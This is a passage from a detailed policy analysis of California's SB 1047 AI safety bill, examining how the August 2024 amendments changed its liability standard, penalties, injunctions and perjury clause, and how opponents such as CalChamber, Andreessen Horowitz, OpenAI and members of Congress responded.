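| 5 June | "provide reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability | Good grounds for confidence, short of practical certainty |
| 20 June to August | "reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | Good grounds for confidence that the protocol kept the risk acceptable |
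| Final text | "take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk | The precautions a reasonable developer would have taken |

Suppose a team of biologists spends a month trying to get a new model to help them design a weapon and fails, but can't rule out that a better technique would work. Under the February wording, that uncertainty would make it hard for the developer to certify the model. Under the June wording, the developer would have to argue that a month of failed attempts justifies confidence in the model. Under the August wording, it would have to argue that a careful developer would not have tested longer or differently.

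Reasonable assurance depends on how strong the evidence about the model is, while reasonable care depends on what the developer does. The difference matters most when the science of testing is weak. If no available test can justify confidence in a model, a developer can't give reasonable assurance however hard it tries, but it might still show that it has been careful.

### Why Wiener changed the standard

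Opponents had said that developers would have to prove that no use of a model could lead to catastrophe. In a letter, a group of researchers at the California Institute of Technology called this "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agrees that such proof would be impossible but says the bill did not require it. When the letter appeared, the text already ruled out any need for full or practical certainty. According to Brookings, this misreading probably helped to get "reasonable assurance" removed from the bill.

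However, a developer could have understood the June standard and still objected because it doubted it could comply. Brookings also acknowledges that discovering everything a large language model can do is difficult, and that the industry was still working out how. Calvin, writing for the bill's sponsors, gave a similar reason for the change, saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers can't foresee every harm.

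The change was a concession, because opponents had objected on the record to the words it removed, and a sponsor's reason for the change matched their objection. SC Media reported that Wiener said he had made some of the August amendments at Anthropic's request. Anthropic had used the phrase "reasonable care" in its July letter.

### How negligence works

Reasonable care is the standard that courts use in negligence, the branch of tort law that deals with careless harm. To win a negligence case, an injured person must prove four things:

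- **Duty:** the defendant had to take care not to injure people in the claimant's position.
- **Breach:** the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person would have been.
- **Causation:** the carelessness led to the injury.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

Mowshowitz borrows an example from Nolo, a legal publisher, in which a woman drives too fast at night with her headlights off and runs a stop sign. She has breached her duty to drive carefully. If she hits a cyclist who would have been safe had she stopped, she has also caused damage and will probably have to pay for it. Nobody can sue her for negligence if she gets home without hitting anyone, even though she was just as careless.

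California's general duty of care comes from section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. An injured person who was also careless bears part of the responsibility. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff listed this section among the existing laws relevant to SB 1047, four months before the bill adopted the same kind of standard.

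An AI developer might breach its duty of care by skipping a safety test that a careful company would have run. The claimant would then have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that the attacker would have failed without the model. Any of these could be hard to prove, especially if the developer kept poor records.

### A worked example

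The best-known attempt to turn reasonable care into a calculation comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, he compared the burden of a precaution with the size of the possible loss and the probability that it would occur. If a precaution costs *B* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *q*, leaving it out looks careless when:

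*B* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on extra testing and safeguards to cut the chance of a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected loss would fall from $10 million (2 percent of $500 million) to $2.5 million. Because that $7.5 million reduction exceeds the $5 million cost, omitting the precaution looks careless.

A second precaution, also costing $5 million, might cut the remaining risk from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent. That would save only $1.5 million, so a developer could reasonably decline to pay for it. Mowshowitz stresses that the standard balances costs against benefits and does not demand every possible precaution. He contrasts it with the standard for nuclear power, which in his view does not balance the two.

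The result depends heavily on the probabilities. If the first precaution cut the risk from 0.2 percent to 0.05 percent, the expected saving would be only $750,000, and leaving it out would look sensible. Nobody had a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of journeys from which an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash. Two honest experts could therefore disagree about the probabilities by a factor of ten and reach opposite conclusions about the same precaution. The size of the loss can matter as much: if the attack would do $50 billion of damage, the expected saving is $75 million even with the lower probabilities.

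Hand's test is only a guide to reasonable care under California law. A jury would not have to do this calculation, and could use expert testimony and industry practice to decide what a careful developer would have done. It might also refuse to put a price on mass casualties.

### How a company's own plan would count against it

The August amendments told courts what to look at when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The California Legislature's final text lists four considerations:

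- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether it was worse than, comparable to or better than the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, both on paper and in practice;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

Anthropic had asked for the first as part of its proposal to rely on deterrence instead of detailed rules. Together they made a company's published plan part of the evidence in any later lawsuit. If the developer in the worked example promised the $5 million precaution in its protocol, then skipped it to meet a release date, it could hardly argue in court that the precaution was not worth the money, because it had already told the public that it was.

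Promising very little would have been risky for a company, because a weak protocol would have counted against it under the first consideration, and again under the third if competitors had better ones. The final text also required enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed its protocol, which limited how far a company could protect itself with vague promises. A company also could not safely avoid looking for dangers to avoid creating a record of them, since the fourth consideration covered the quality of its investigation.

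The comparison with other companies could have raised standards over time. If one developer added a useful test, the others would have had a reason to follow, because their protocols would otherwise look inferior. The comparison could also have protected a careless industry, since a bad protocol looks normal when every competitor has a similar one. The Legislature called the considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found a developer careless even if its protocol matched its competitors'. Hand dealt with the same problem in 1932, when he held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry did not carry them.

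The announcement of the amendments also mentioned federal safety standards. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes reasonable care as including "elements like adherence to NIST [National Institute of Standards and Technology] safety standards". That overstates the standards' role in the final text, since none of the four considerations mentions NIST and developers still only had to "consider" its guidance. Mowshowitz called this a weak requirement, but thought it made clear that such guidance would help to determine what was reasonable.

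### Whether the new standard was weaker

Brookings concludes that the change probably meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". It says reasonable assurance probably demanded more care and more confidence in the results, but courts had much less experience with it. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, also called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard" and listed the change among the amendments with the biggest practical effect. This reading fits how accountants use "reasonable assurance", which is to mean high but not absolute confidence that a company's accounts contain no serious errors.

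*AI Safety Regulation Gets Real*, an article in the newsletter Accountable AI, disagrees and describes the two standards as functionally the same. It was answering the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that nobody can be certain that a frontier model "cannot enable critical harm". The article accepts this but says that the bill required only the preventive steps that a similar developer would normally take.

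The two standards would often have led to the same result. A developer that skipped obvious tests would have failed both, and one that thoroughly tested a clearly harmless model would have passed both. They differ when a developer has done everything the field knows how to do and still can't tell whether its model is dangerous. That developer can't give reasonable assurance, but whether it has taken reasonable care depends on what it does next, because a careful company might decide not to release the model. Mowshowitz took this view, writing that a developer unable to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place should stop until it had fixed the problem. The August change would have weakened the bill only slightly if courts had agreed with him, but much more if they had accepted that a developer was careful as long as it ran the tests its competitors ran.

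The August amendments also kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and this ban makes no reference to care. A developer that tested diligently but missed a danger might have met its duties of care and still broken the ban. It could have argued that a risk is unreasonable only if a careful company would have recognised it, and the bill's text does not settle that question. If that argument failed, the ban would have preserved part of what the bill lost when reasonable assurance was removed.

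### Paying for harm that a careful developer could not prevent

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI objected to making consequences depend on the quality of a developer's plan at all. It argued that because nobody yet knew how to build highly reliable frontier systems, companies should face consequences for a catastrophe whether or not the Attorney General could prove their plan had failed to "provide reasonable assurance". It also called for consequences for smaller harms that showed a catastrophe had been reasonably likely. The commentary addressed the earlier wording, but its argument applies equally to reasonable care, since the state would still have had to prove the developer was at fault.

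The alternative is strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In the worked example, the $5 million precaution leaves a 0.5 percent chance of a $500 million attack, or $2.5 million in expected losses. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if an attack happens anyway, so the victims bear the loss. Strict liability shifts that loss to the developer, as far as it can pay, which gives it a reason to look for safety measures that no court would know to expect, or to leave a marginal model unreleased.

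Mowshowitz thought that developers should prefer reasonable care to strict liability, under which "all that matters is that the harm did happen", and to a fixed government checklist, under which officials would choose the tests. His argument explains why a company might accept the standard, but does not show that the standard protects the public best. The Institute's argument is stronger on that point if courts can identify which model contributed to a disaster and its developer can afford to pay.

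### What developers already owed under existing law

Some commentators thought that AI developers already had a duty to take reasonable care. Brookings wrote that existing tort law imposed this duty, so SB 1047 largely clarified what it meant for frontier models. Mowshowitz expected that a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would be sued under current law and probably lose, perhaps with large punitive damages. On this view, opponents of the standard were objecting to a duty that developers already shared with drivers, doctors and software companies.

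The argument is persuasive about compensation after a disaster, but it does not cover what happens before one. A careless driver who gets home safely has not committed the tort of negligence, because nobody has suffered damage. Under SB 1047, a developer that failed to take reasonable care would have violated the statute even if no harm resulted, although the penalties would then have been limited.

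The bill would also have made it easier to find out whether a developer had been careful. Someone suing under ordinary negligence law must usually obtain a company's internal documents through the courts. Under SB 1047, some of this evidence would already have been in published protocols and audit reports. Mowshowitz considered transparency the bill's main addition to current law. He thought the main differences after a catastrophe would be that courts could consider the protocol and risk assessment, and that the Attorney General would clearly have the right to sue.

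The final text described these new duties as "cumulative" with other legal obligations and preserved people's existing rights. A developer could not have defeated a victim's negligence claim merely by showing that it had complied with SB 1047. A victim might also have been able to use a violation as evidence, because California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury it was meant to prevent. This presumption would have helped most when a developer broke a specific duty, such as keeping test records. It would have added little to a claim that the developer broke the general duty of care, since the victim would still have had to prove carelessness.

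### Harm done by someone else

Existing law was least certain in the case that most worried the bill's authors, where a criminal uses a model to attack people. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime. A developer could argue that it owed the victims no duty to control a stranger, or that the attacker's decision, rather than its own carelessness, caused the harm. The victims could reply that the developer had increased the danger by releasing a model it should have known criminals would misuse.

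Brookings reports that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that published such a model could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable. Brookings thought a jury might find it careless to release a model with dangerous capabilities and no restrictions. It added that SB 1047 would change open-weight developers' legal position only to the extent that existing tort law did not already hold them to a similar standard.

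SB 1047 would have removed much of the doubt about developers' duty. It expressly required them to take reasonable care over models that might directly cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. In a case brought by the Attorney General, a developer could no longer have argued that it had no duty to guard against other people's crimes, though it could still have argued that it had been careful or that its model had made no material difference.

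Calvin may have been right that a California court would eventually have ruled the same way under ordinary tort law. But a company deciding in 2025 how much to spend on safety would not have known that, and its lawyers could have advised that it had a reasonable chance of escaping liability if a terrorist used its model. Under the bill, they would have had to advise that the chance was lower.

### Whether "reasonable care" was any clearer

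Some critics found the new standard as vague as the old one. Dane Grace, a technical solutions manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, told SC Media that the change raised further concerns: "Who evaluates this? A government board?" Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the whole set of amendments "window dressing". On 15 August, the day the amendments were announced, eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill was "premature" because the field had no standard safety frameworks.

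A court would have made the final decision on Grace's question, after hearing from experts. An auditor would have formed a view earlier, and the Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's guidance, but neither could have found a developer liable. The standard was still imprecise, and Mowshowitz, who defended it, acknowledged that reasonable care ultimately means "whatever judges and juries decide it means".

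The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had raised a related concern in April. They noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, but thought it appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and duties that the bill might be hard to interpret. The August amendments did not fix this. The final text uses "reasonable care" five times in the section on developers' duties, often alongside other uses of "reasonable" or "reasonably". One clause would have required developers to "take reasonable care to ensure, to the extent reasonably possible", that people can trace a model's actions back to it. A court would have had to decide whether "to the extent reasonably possible" added anything to "reasonable care".

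Accountable AI defended the flexibility in the second part of its article. It argued that AI safety is still developing, so even a conscientious company has no clear rules to follow, and that a flexible standard lets the law account for this. A precise list of tests would have been easier to follow, but it might have become obsolete within a year.

Reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent behind it, as Brookings noted, but the cases concern activities such as driving and medicine. A judge could learn from them how to approach the question, though not how many biologists should test a model or for how long. The first developers subject to the bill would have had to work that out largely from one another's published protocols.

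## Penalties and court orders before any harm

Until August 2024, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a fine of up to 10 percent of a model's cost from a developer that broke the bill's rules, even if the model never hurt anyone. The August amendments limited these fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk. But the amendments also seem to have made it easier to obtain a court order before any harm, one of the powers that still worried Anthropic.

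### What the state could ask for

The early versions of the bill gave the state five tools. The state could seek civil penalties, which are fines that a court imposes in a lawsuit, without a criminal trial. It could also seek injunctions, which order someone to do something or to stop doing it, and orders to shut down or delete a model, which are a drastic kind of injunction. It could seek damages to compensate people for their losses. Finally, a person who signed a false certificate could be prosecuted for perjury.

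| Tool | March text | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on a developer, as a percentage of cost | Any violation | Any violation | Violations that cause harm or pose an imminent risk |
| Injunction | Harm or imminent risk | Probably the same | Any violation, if the court finds an injunction justified |
| Order to shut down or delete a model | Harm or imminent risk | Probably the same | Not named, but within the court's general powers |
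| Damages | Harm or imminent risk | Available | Available, including punitive damages |
| Prosecution for perjury | False certificate | False certificate | Removed |

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of the March text, the Attorney General needed reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the bill to sue. A court could then grant an injunction, damages, or an order to delete the model or shut it down, but only in response to "harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The fine, which had no such condition, could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. The official summary of the April text, in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also attached the fine to "a violation of these provisions" without mentioning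 harm.

Under this arrangement, if a developer skipped a required test and nothing went wrong, the state could take millions of dollars from it but could not get an order making it run the test. This was odd for a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, since an injunction can stop a company from doing something dangerous, while a fine punishes it for what it has already done. After August, the bill made injunctions easier to obtain than fines.

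### What the Assembly Judiciary Committee changed

In June, Wiener promised to restructure the bill's enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passed the bill with amendments on 2 July. Foley & Lardner's account of the resulting text lists orders to modify a model as well as orders to shut it down or delete it. It also lists legal costs and declaratory relief, in which a court rules on what the law requires without ordering anyone to act. None of these appears in the June summary of the Attorney General's powers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Orders to modify a model were useful because a judge could tell a developer to restore a missing safeguard instead of having to choose between leaving a dangerous model alone and destroying it.

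The July text also gave the Labor Commissioner a role in enforcing the whistleblower rules. It kept the fines for violations that had done no harm; Calvin lists their removal among the August amendments. It probably also kept the special conditions for injunctions, because Calvin describes the August text as simplifying "the conditions for a court granting injunctive relief".

### The August limit on fines

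The California Legislature's final text allows a percentage fine on a developer only for a violation, on or after 1 January 2026, that does at least one of the following:

- causes death or bodily harm to another person;
- causes harm to property, or its theft or misappropriation;
- constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

Calvin wrote that the change was meant to avoid "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement". The change was a documented concession, because Anthropic had asked in July for much less enforcement before any harm occurred. CalChamber had also called the bill's penalties "excessively harsh" in April.

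The state could seek the fine for harm that was not a critical harm. A violation that injured one person or damaged one building would be enough, even if the damage was far below $500 million. The reference to theft might also have let the state seek a fine before anyone used stolen model weights. If a developer neglected the cybersecurity that the bill required and someone stole the weights, the state could argue that the violation had caused a theft of property.

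The words "imminent risk," which the bill doesn't define, also left some room for fines before harm. A model that was already helping a known group build a weapon would surely qualify. A public model that some unknown group might misuse next year is a less clear case, since "imminent" ordinarily means about to happen.

Amendments also reduced the amount used to calculate the fine. The March and June versions used the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The final text used only the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices. If a developer spent $200 million on computing, $50 million on data and $100 million on staff, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $25 million under the earlier formula and $20 million under the final one.

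In every version of the bill from March onwards, courts could make a developer's affiliated companies pay the fine if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, for example by putting the model in a subsidiary with no money.

Damages changed less in practice. The final text does not require harm for damages, but a court can compensate people only for losses they have suffered. The text also allows punitive damages, which California's Civil Code reserves for defendants who acted with malice, oppression or fraud. A developer that concealed a known danger would have been the most likely target.

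Some smaller fines required no harm. The state could fine the operator of a large computing cluster up to $50,000 for a first failure to carry out the customer checks, such as recording a customer's internet address, and up to $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Auditors faced similar fines. A company that retaliated against a whistleblower could owe the penalty already set by the Labor Code, up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. But the state could not fine a developer for ignoring its entire safety protocol unless harm or an imminent risk resulted.

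### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on the computing power to train a model. In its safety and security protocol, the developer commits to two months of tests for biological misuse. It skips the tests to meet a release date, and a year passes without incident.

Under the July text, a court could fine a developer that skipped the required tests on a $200 million model up to 10 percent of that cost, or $20 million. If the developer then skipped the tests on a second model of the same cost, the maximum would rise to 30 percent, or $60 million. Under the final text, it would owe no percentage fine for either model, as long as neither caused harm or created an imminent risk. The Attorney General could still ask a court to make the developer run the tests, or to stop it from offering the model until it had, and could recover the state's legal costs. The annual audit report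 would have helped the state learn that the tests had been skipped.

The final text does not explain how to count violations. If a developer skipped a test, failed to keep records, filed an inaccurate statement, neglected its annual review and hired no auditor, a court might treat these as one violation or five. Five would raise the maximum penalty to $20 million plus four times $60 million, or $260 million, which is more than the model's computing cost. The $10 million limit on related violations applied to cluster operators and auditors but not to developers. A court would be unlikely to impose the full $260 million, but a developer's lawyers would have had to mention the possibility.

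In addition to the threat of a lawsuit after a disaster, the fine could give a developer a reason to run tests. In a hypothetical case, the skipped tests would have cost $5 million and cut the chance of a $500 million attack by 1.5 percentage points. Under the July text, if the developer had a 30 percent chance of being caught and paying the maximum fine, skipping the tests would cost it an average of $6 million in fines, more than the tests would have cost.

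Under the final text, the developer pays only if the attack happens. Its expected cost is 1.5 percent of $520 million (the damage plus the maximum fine), or $7.8 million, which is also enough to make the tests worthwhile. But this assumes the victims and the state can always prove that skipping the tests led to the attack. If they could prove it only one time in four, the expected cost would fall to about $2 million, and the developer would save money by skipping the tests. Fines before harm are therefore most useful when the cause of a disaster would be hard to prove, because the state needs to show only that the developer broke the rule.

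### Whether to punish a breach before anything goes wrong

Opponents feared that the state would punish developers for breaking rules that nobody could define precisely. Police can fine a driver for speeding even if the driver hits nothing, but the speed limit is posted. The bill set no number of tests that would satisfy its standard of care. With up to $20 million at stake, a developer might run useless tests or delay a harmless model to protect itself.

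This is a good argument against fining a developer whose protocol falls short of an uncertain standard. It is much weaker in the worked example, where the developer ignored a rule it had written. Anthropic's July proposal drew the same distinction and would have let the state act before any harm against a company that failed to implement its own protocol. The August text ruled out a fine in that case, which gave developers more protection than Anthropic had asked for, though the state could still seek an injunction.

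The supporters' main argument was that a fine cannot undo a catastrophe. A fine would also be small in comparison, since the $20 million fine in the example is only 4 percent of the bill's $500 million damage floor. The think tank's warning against waiting for concrete harms, which legislative staff had quoted, is about when governments should start regulating. It supports passing a law before a disaster but does not settle whether that law should include fines for violations that have done no harm.

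An injunction fits the supporters' argument better than a fine because it can stop a dangerous release directly, but only if the Attorney General learns of the danger in time. After the August amendments, the bill no longer provided for a specialist office to review developers' filings, and a developer could wait until 30 days after release to submit its first statement of compliance. By then, a court could still order the company to cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it could not recall published weights.

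The threat of a fine could have made a developer more careful before release, even if the state would probably not discover a violation until months later. The August amendments removed most of this deterrent. The final text does not require any event before a court can grant an injunction, so Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, misread it when it wrote that the Attorney General could now seek one only "after an event".

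### Why Anthropic still objected to injunctions

Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August that the Attorney General's remaining power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred was much narrower than the earlier enforcement powers but "still a vector for overreach".

The letter does not give an example, but an Attorney General might ask a court to block a model's release until the developer has run a particular test. If the court agreed, officials would in effect be choosing the company's safety tests, as Amodei feared they might do through the auditors. The order could also cost the developer more than a fine. If the model would earn $50 million a month, a two-month delay would cost $100 million in sales, five times the maximum fine for a first violation in the worked example.

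Amodei was right that the amendments had greatly reduced enforcement before harm, as far as fines were concerned. But they seem to have made injunctions before harm easier to obtain. The March and June versions allowed injunctions only after harm or when a risk was imminent, and the final text drops both conditions.

Calvin thought the existing law on injunctions was enough protection. He explained that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, meaning harm that money could not put right. He called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". A late incident report would rarely meet it, while the planned release of a model that could help someone start an epidemic probably would. If he was right, the bill didn't need a special condition, because a judge would already refuse to issue an order over a trivial violation.

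Calvin's summary is more reassuring about private lawsuits than about lawsuits brought by the state. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a public body seeks a preliminary injunction under an ordinance that expressly provides for injunctions, and will probably win the case, courts should presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the court then weighs the two harms. Courts applied this approach in 2020, when the Attorney General won a preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft over their treatment of drivers as independent contractors.

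SB 1047 also expressly provided for injunctions, so the Attorney General could have invoked the same presumption. A developer facing a long delay might well have rebutted it, and a judge would still have had to decide that the developer was probably breaking the law. Even so, Amodei's concern had a firmer legal basis than Calvin's account suggests. How much that concern mattered would have depended on how often the Attorney General sued over disputed questions of safety science rather than clear breaches such as a missing protocol.

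### Shutdown and deletion

In April, CalChamber included "model deletion" in its list of harsh penalties, but acknowledged that the state could seek deletion only if there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

The August amendments removed the bill's references to shutdown and deletion. A court could still have ordered either, but the change probably made such orders less likely. Under the earlier text, the Attorney General could have argued that legislators had specifically approved deletion as a remedy. Without that wording, the state would have had to persuade a judge that nothing milder, such as withdrawing the model from sale or storing the weights securely, would protect the public.

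A shutdown can be reversed, but it carries risks because hospitals or power companies might come to depend on a model. The final text required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Courts had no such duty, but a judge deciding whether to order a shutdown would have had good reason to consider the same risk.

### What the perjury clause did

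The bill required developers to certify facts to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury, which CalChamber described as "potentially criminal liability". When Wiener's office announced the August amendments, it accused opponents of misrepresenting the clause and said a civil penalty would deter companies from lying to the government just as well.

Neither description was complete. Under California law, a person commits perjury by wilfully making a material statement they know to be false, under oath or under penalty of perjury. The maximum sentence is four years in prison. The clause would therefore not have made it a crime for an executive to honestly misjudge a model as safe, even if the model later caused a disaster.

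But the Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. Executives therefore had some reason to worry if they certified without qualification that a model not yet trained would have no hazardous capability, while aware that nobody could know this. An honest belief in the statement would still have been a defence, and executives could have reduced the risk by stating any doubts in the certificate.

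The opponents' fear was better founded before 20 June, when the bill still contained the safety exemption. After that, the certificate concerned the company's compliance with the bill. It had to include an assessment of the harms the model might cause and of the risk that the protocol would not prevent them, and a description of how the signing officer had checked compliance. An officer could do this truthfully while admitting uncertainty. But the officer also had to swear that the company had met the bill's requirements, including its disputed standard of reasonable assurance, and a cautious person might have hesitated to do that.

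The August amendments replaced the sworn certificate with an unsworn statement of compliance to the Attorney General. CalChamber and Anthropic got the change they wanted, even though Wiener's office did not accept the opponents' description of the clause.

Wiener's office said that civil penalties would replace criminal ones, but the final text only partly provides for this. A developer that lied in its statement would have violated the bill, but the percentage fine would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Calvin wrote that the new statements "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency". California already makes it a crime to knowingly file certain false documents with a public office, so an executive who lied might still have faced prosecution under that law.

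## Which opponents changed their position

Nearly every major organisation that had opposed SB 1047 before the August 2024 amendments still opposed it afterwards. Anthropic (2024), which had never formally opposed the bill, went from refusing to support the July text to judging that the August text would probably do more good than harm. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day.

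Several of SB 1047's opponents acknowledged that Wiener had improved the bill but still opposed it, for reasons that amendments could not address. By contrast, Andrews reports in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that technology groups dropped their opposition to SB 942, a bill on labelling AI-generated content, after negotiations in the same session.

### Opponents who acknowledged the amendments

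CalChamber's coalition commented on the bill at almost every stage, so its position is the easiest to follow. On 26 March, CalChamber (2024) applauded the bill's intent but suggested that legislators let the US AI Safety Institute finish its work before considering protocols tied to federal standards. Its objections included criminal liability, the new Frontier Model Division and the catch-22 over testing before training.

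The Legislature had removed all three by 23 August, when the coalition appealed to Assembly members in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024). The coalition acknowledged that the amendments touched on perjury and "the timing of training", but wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. It no longer described conditions under which it might consider such rules, as it had in March.

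Some of the coalition's criticism was out of date. In a May letter published by one of its members, the software trade association SIIA (2024), the coalition called the change from a "positive safety determination" to a "limited duty exemption" a "distinction without a difference". That was largely fair at the time. But on 9 August, CalChamber (2024) still said that developers had to make a positive safety determination before training. The limited duty exemption had replaced that requirement, and the privacy committee had removed the exemption itself seven weeks earlier. Later in August, CalChamber compared developers to engine designers who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car with their engine, although the final text required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. These mistakes make it doubtful that further redrafting would have won the coalition over.

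Andreessen Horowitz got several of the narrower changes it wanted. The firm had objected in its letter of 2 August to the perjury clause, the rules on fine-tuning and the wording of the shutdown duty, and all three changed in its favour. It had also feared that a planned advisory committee on open-source models could only add to the burdens on those models, and that competitors could obtain confidential audit reports through public records requests. The final text dropped the committee and let developers redact the reports. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, still dismissed the amendments as window dressing, and SC Media quoted him as saying that they "don't address the real issues".

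Casado was right that the firm's larger objections remained. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce and that it would reach start-ups. The start-up argument was weak. The firm pointed out that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but the bill's threshold counted only the computing used to train a model, not a company's funding. The firm also listed three models, including Llama 3.1, as above the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning an existing covered model, and Meta had trained Llama 3.1 from scratch.

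In late August, eight groups asked Newsom to veto the bill in a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association. They accepted that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments "in good faith", but objected to two of the results. They thought the average cloud prices behind the cost threshold would be difficult or impossible to determine, because cloud companies negotiate prices with individual customers. They also complained that the Legislature had reduced CalCompute, the part of the bill they liked, to a feasibility study.

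### The House Democrats

The two members of Congress who praised the amendments most warmly still wanted the bill to fail. On 7 August, Lofgren (2024) asked the Legislature to put the bill aside for further study. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats urged Newsom to veto it if it passed. The Los Angeles Times (2024) named the others as Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology reported that the eight conceded it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation. They were writing about the July text, because the Appropriations Committee announced its amendments the same day.

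Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that Wiener had made "great improvements". They especially praised the new public reporting requirements and supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. But they concluded that the bill, "even as amended, would be adverse to the national interest".

Lofgren still opposed the bill, but some of her reasons changed. On 7 August she had warned that nobody would build a product on a model its developer could switch off at any time. Wiener (2024) replied that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession, and the August amendments made this clearer. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo did not repeat the complaint, but they argued that states should defer to Congress on this subject, which Lofgren had not argued on 7 August.

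Lofgren and Eshoo also objected to the bill's narrow scope. They argued that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies might gain influence over the regulator and use it to protect their position. They wanted a way for small firms to meet the same requirements. Wiener could hardly satisfy both them and the opponents who feared the bill would hurt start-ups.

### The argument that only Congress should act

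OpenAI's main objection was that a state, rather than the federal government, was regulating the safety of frontier AI. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (2024), supported the bill's aim of ensuring that companies develop frontier systems safely. But he wrote that preventing AI-assisted weapons was a matter of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise. He argued that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China. He thought states should deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

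Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His claim was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety and security protocols and the Board of Frontier Models, but his complaint was that state officials would oversee them.

The amendments had already weakened two of Kwon's arguments. The state needed fewer of the specialists he was worried about once the Frontier Model Division was removed, and its guidance had to be consistent with that of the federal AI Safety Institute. His federal alternative was also weak. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported: one to give the Institute congressional backing, one to widen access to research resources and one on AI education. As he described them, none would have required developers to test their models,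 and the White House commitments he praised were voluntary.

Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". According to Andrews, Wiener also argued that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had followed OpenAI's reasoning.

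Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal interference, but they thought the national interest was greater in regulating AI. They argued that only the federal government could negotiate international rules, and that if California restricted the release of a model's weights, someone could publish them in another state and Californians could still download them. Wiener had already told Lofgren that the bill's duties would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, pointing out that the bill's text did not require any connection with the state. Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to resolve the disagreement.

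In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, and both sides cited it. Wiener argued that the bill was workable because standards were emerging, while CalChamber argued that federal action made the bill unnecessary. The guidance was voluntary, so it supports Wiener's claim better than CalChamber's.

National groups sent Newsom two more letters after the amendments. On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. On 30 August SIIA and the consumer technology trade group CTA (2024) called the federal institute's work the sensible way forward. Neither letter discusses the amendments. CalChamber had argued since March that certain problems "demand federal solutions", so opponents were already raising this objection before Wiener met their others. He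 could have met it in full only by withdrawing the bill.

### The prediction that companies would leave

Many opponents predicted that the bill would drive AI companies out of California. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, published on 12 August 2024 by a foundation affiliated with CalChamber, makes the most detailed case for this. Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or move away.

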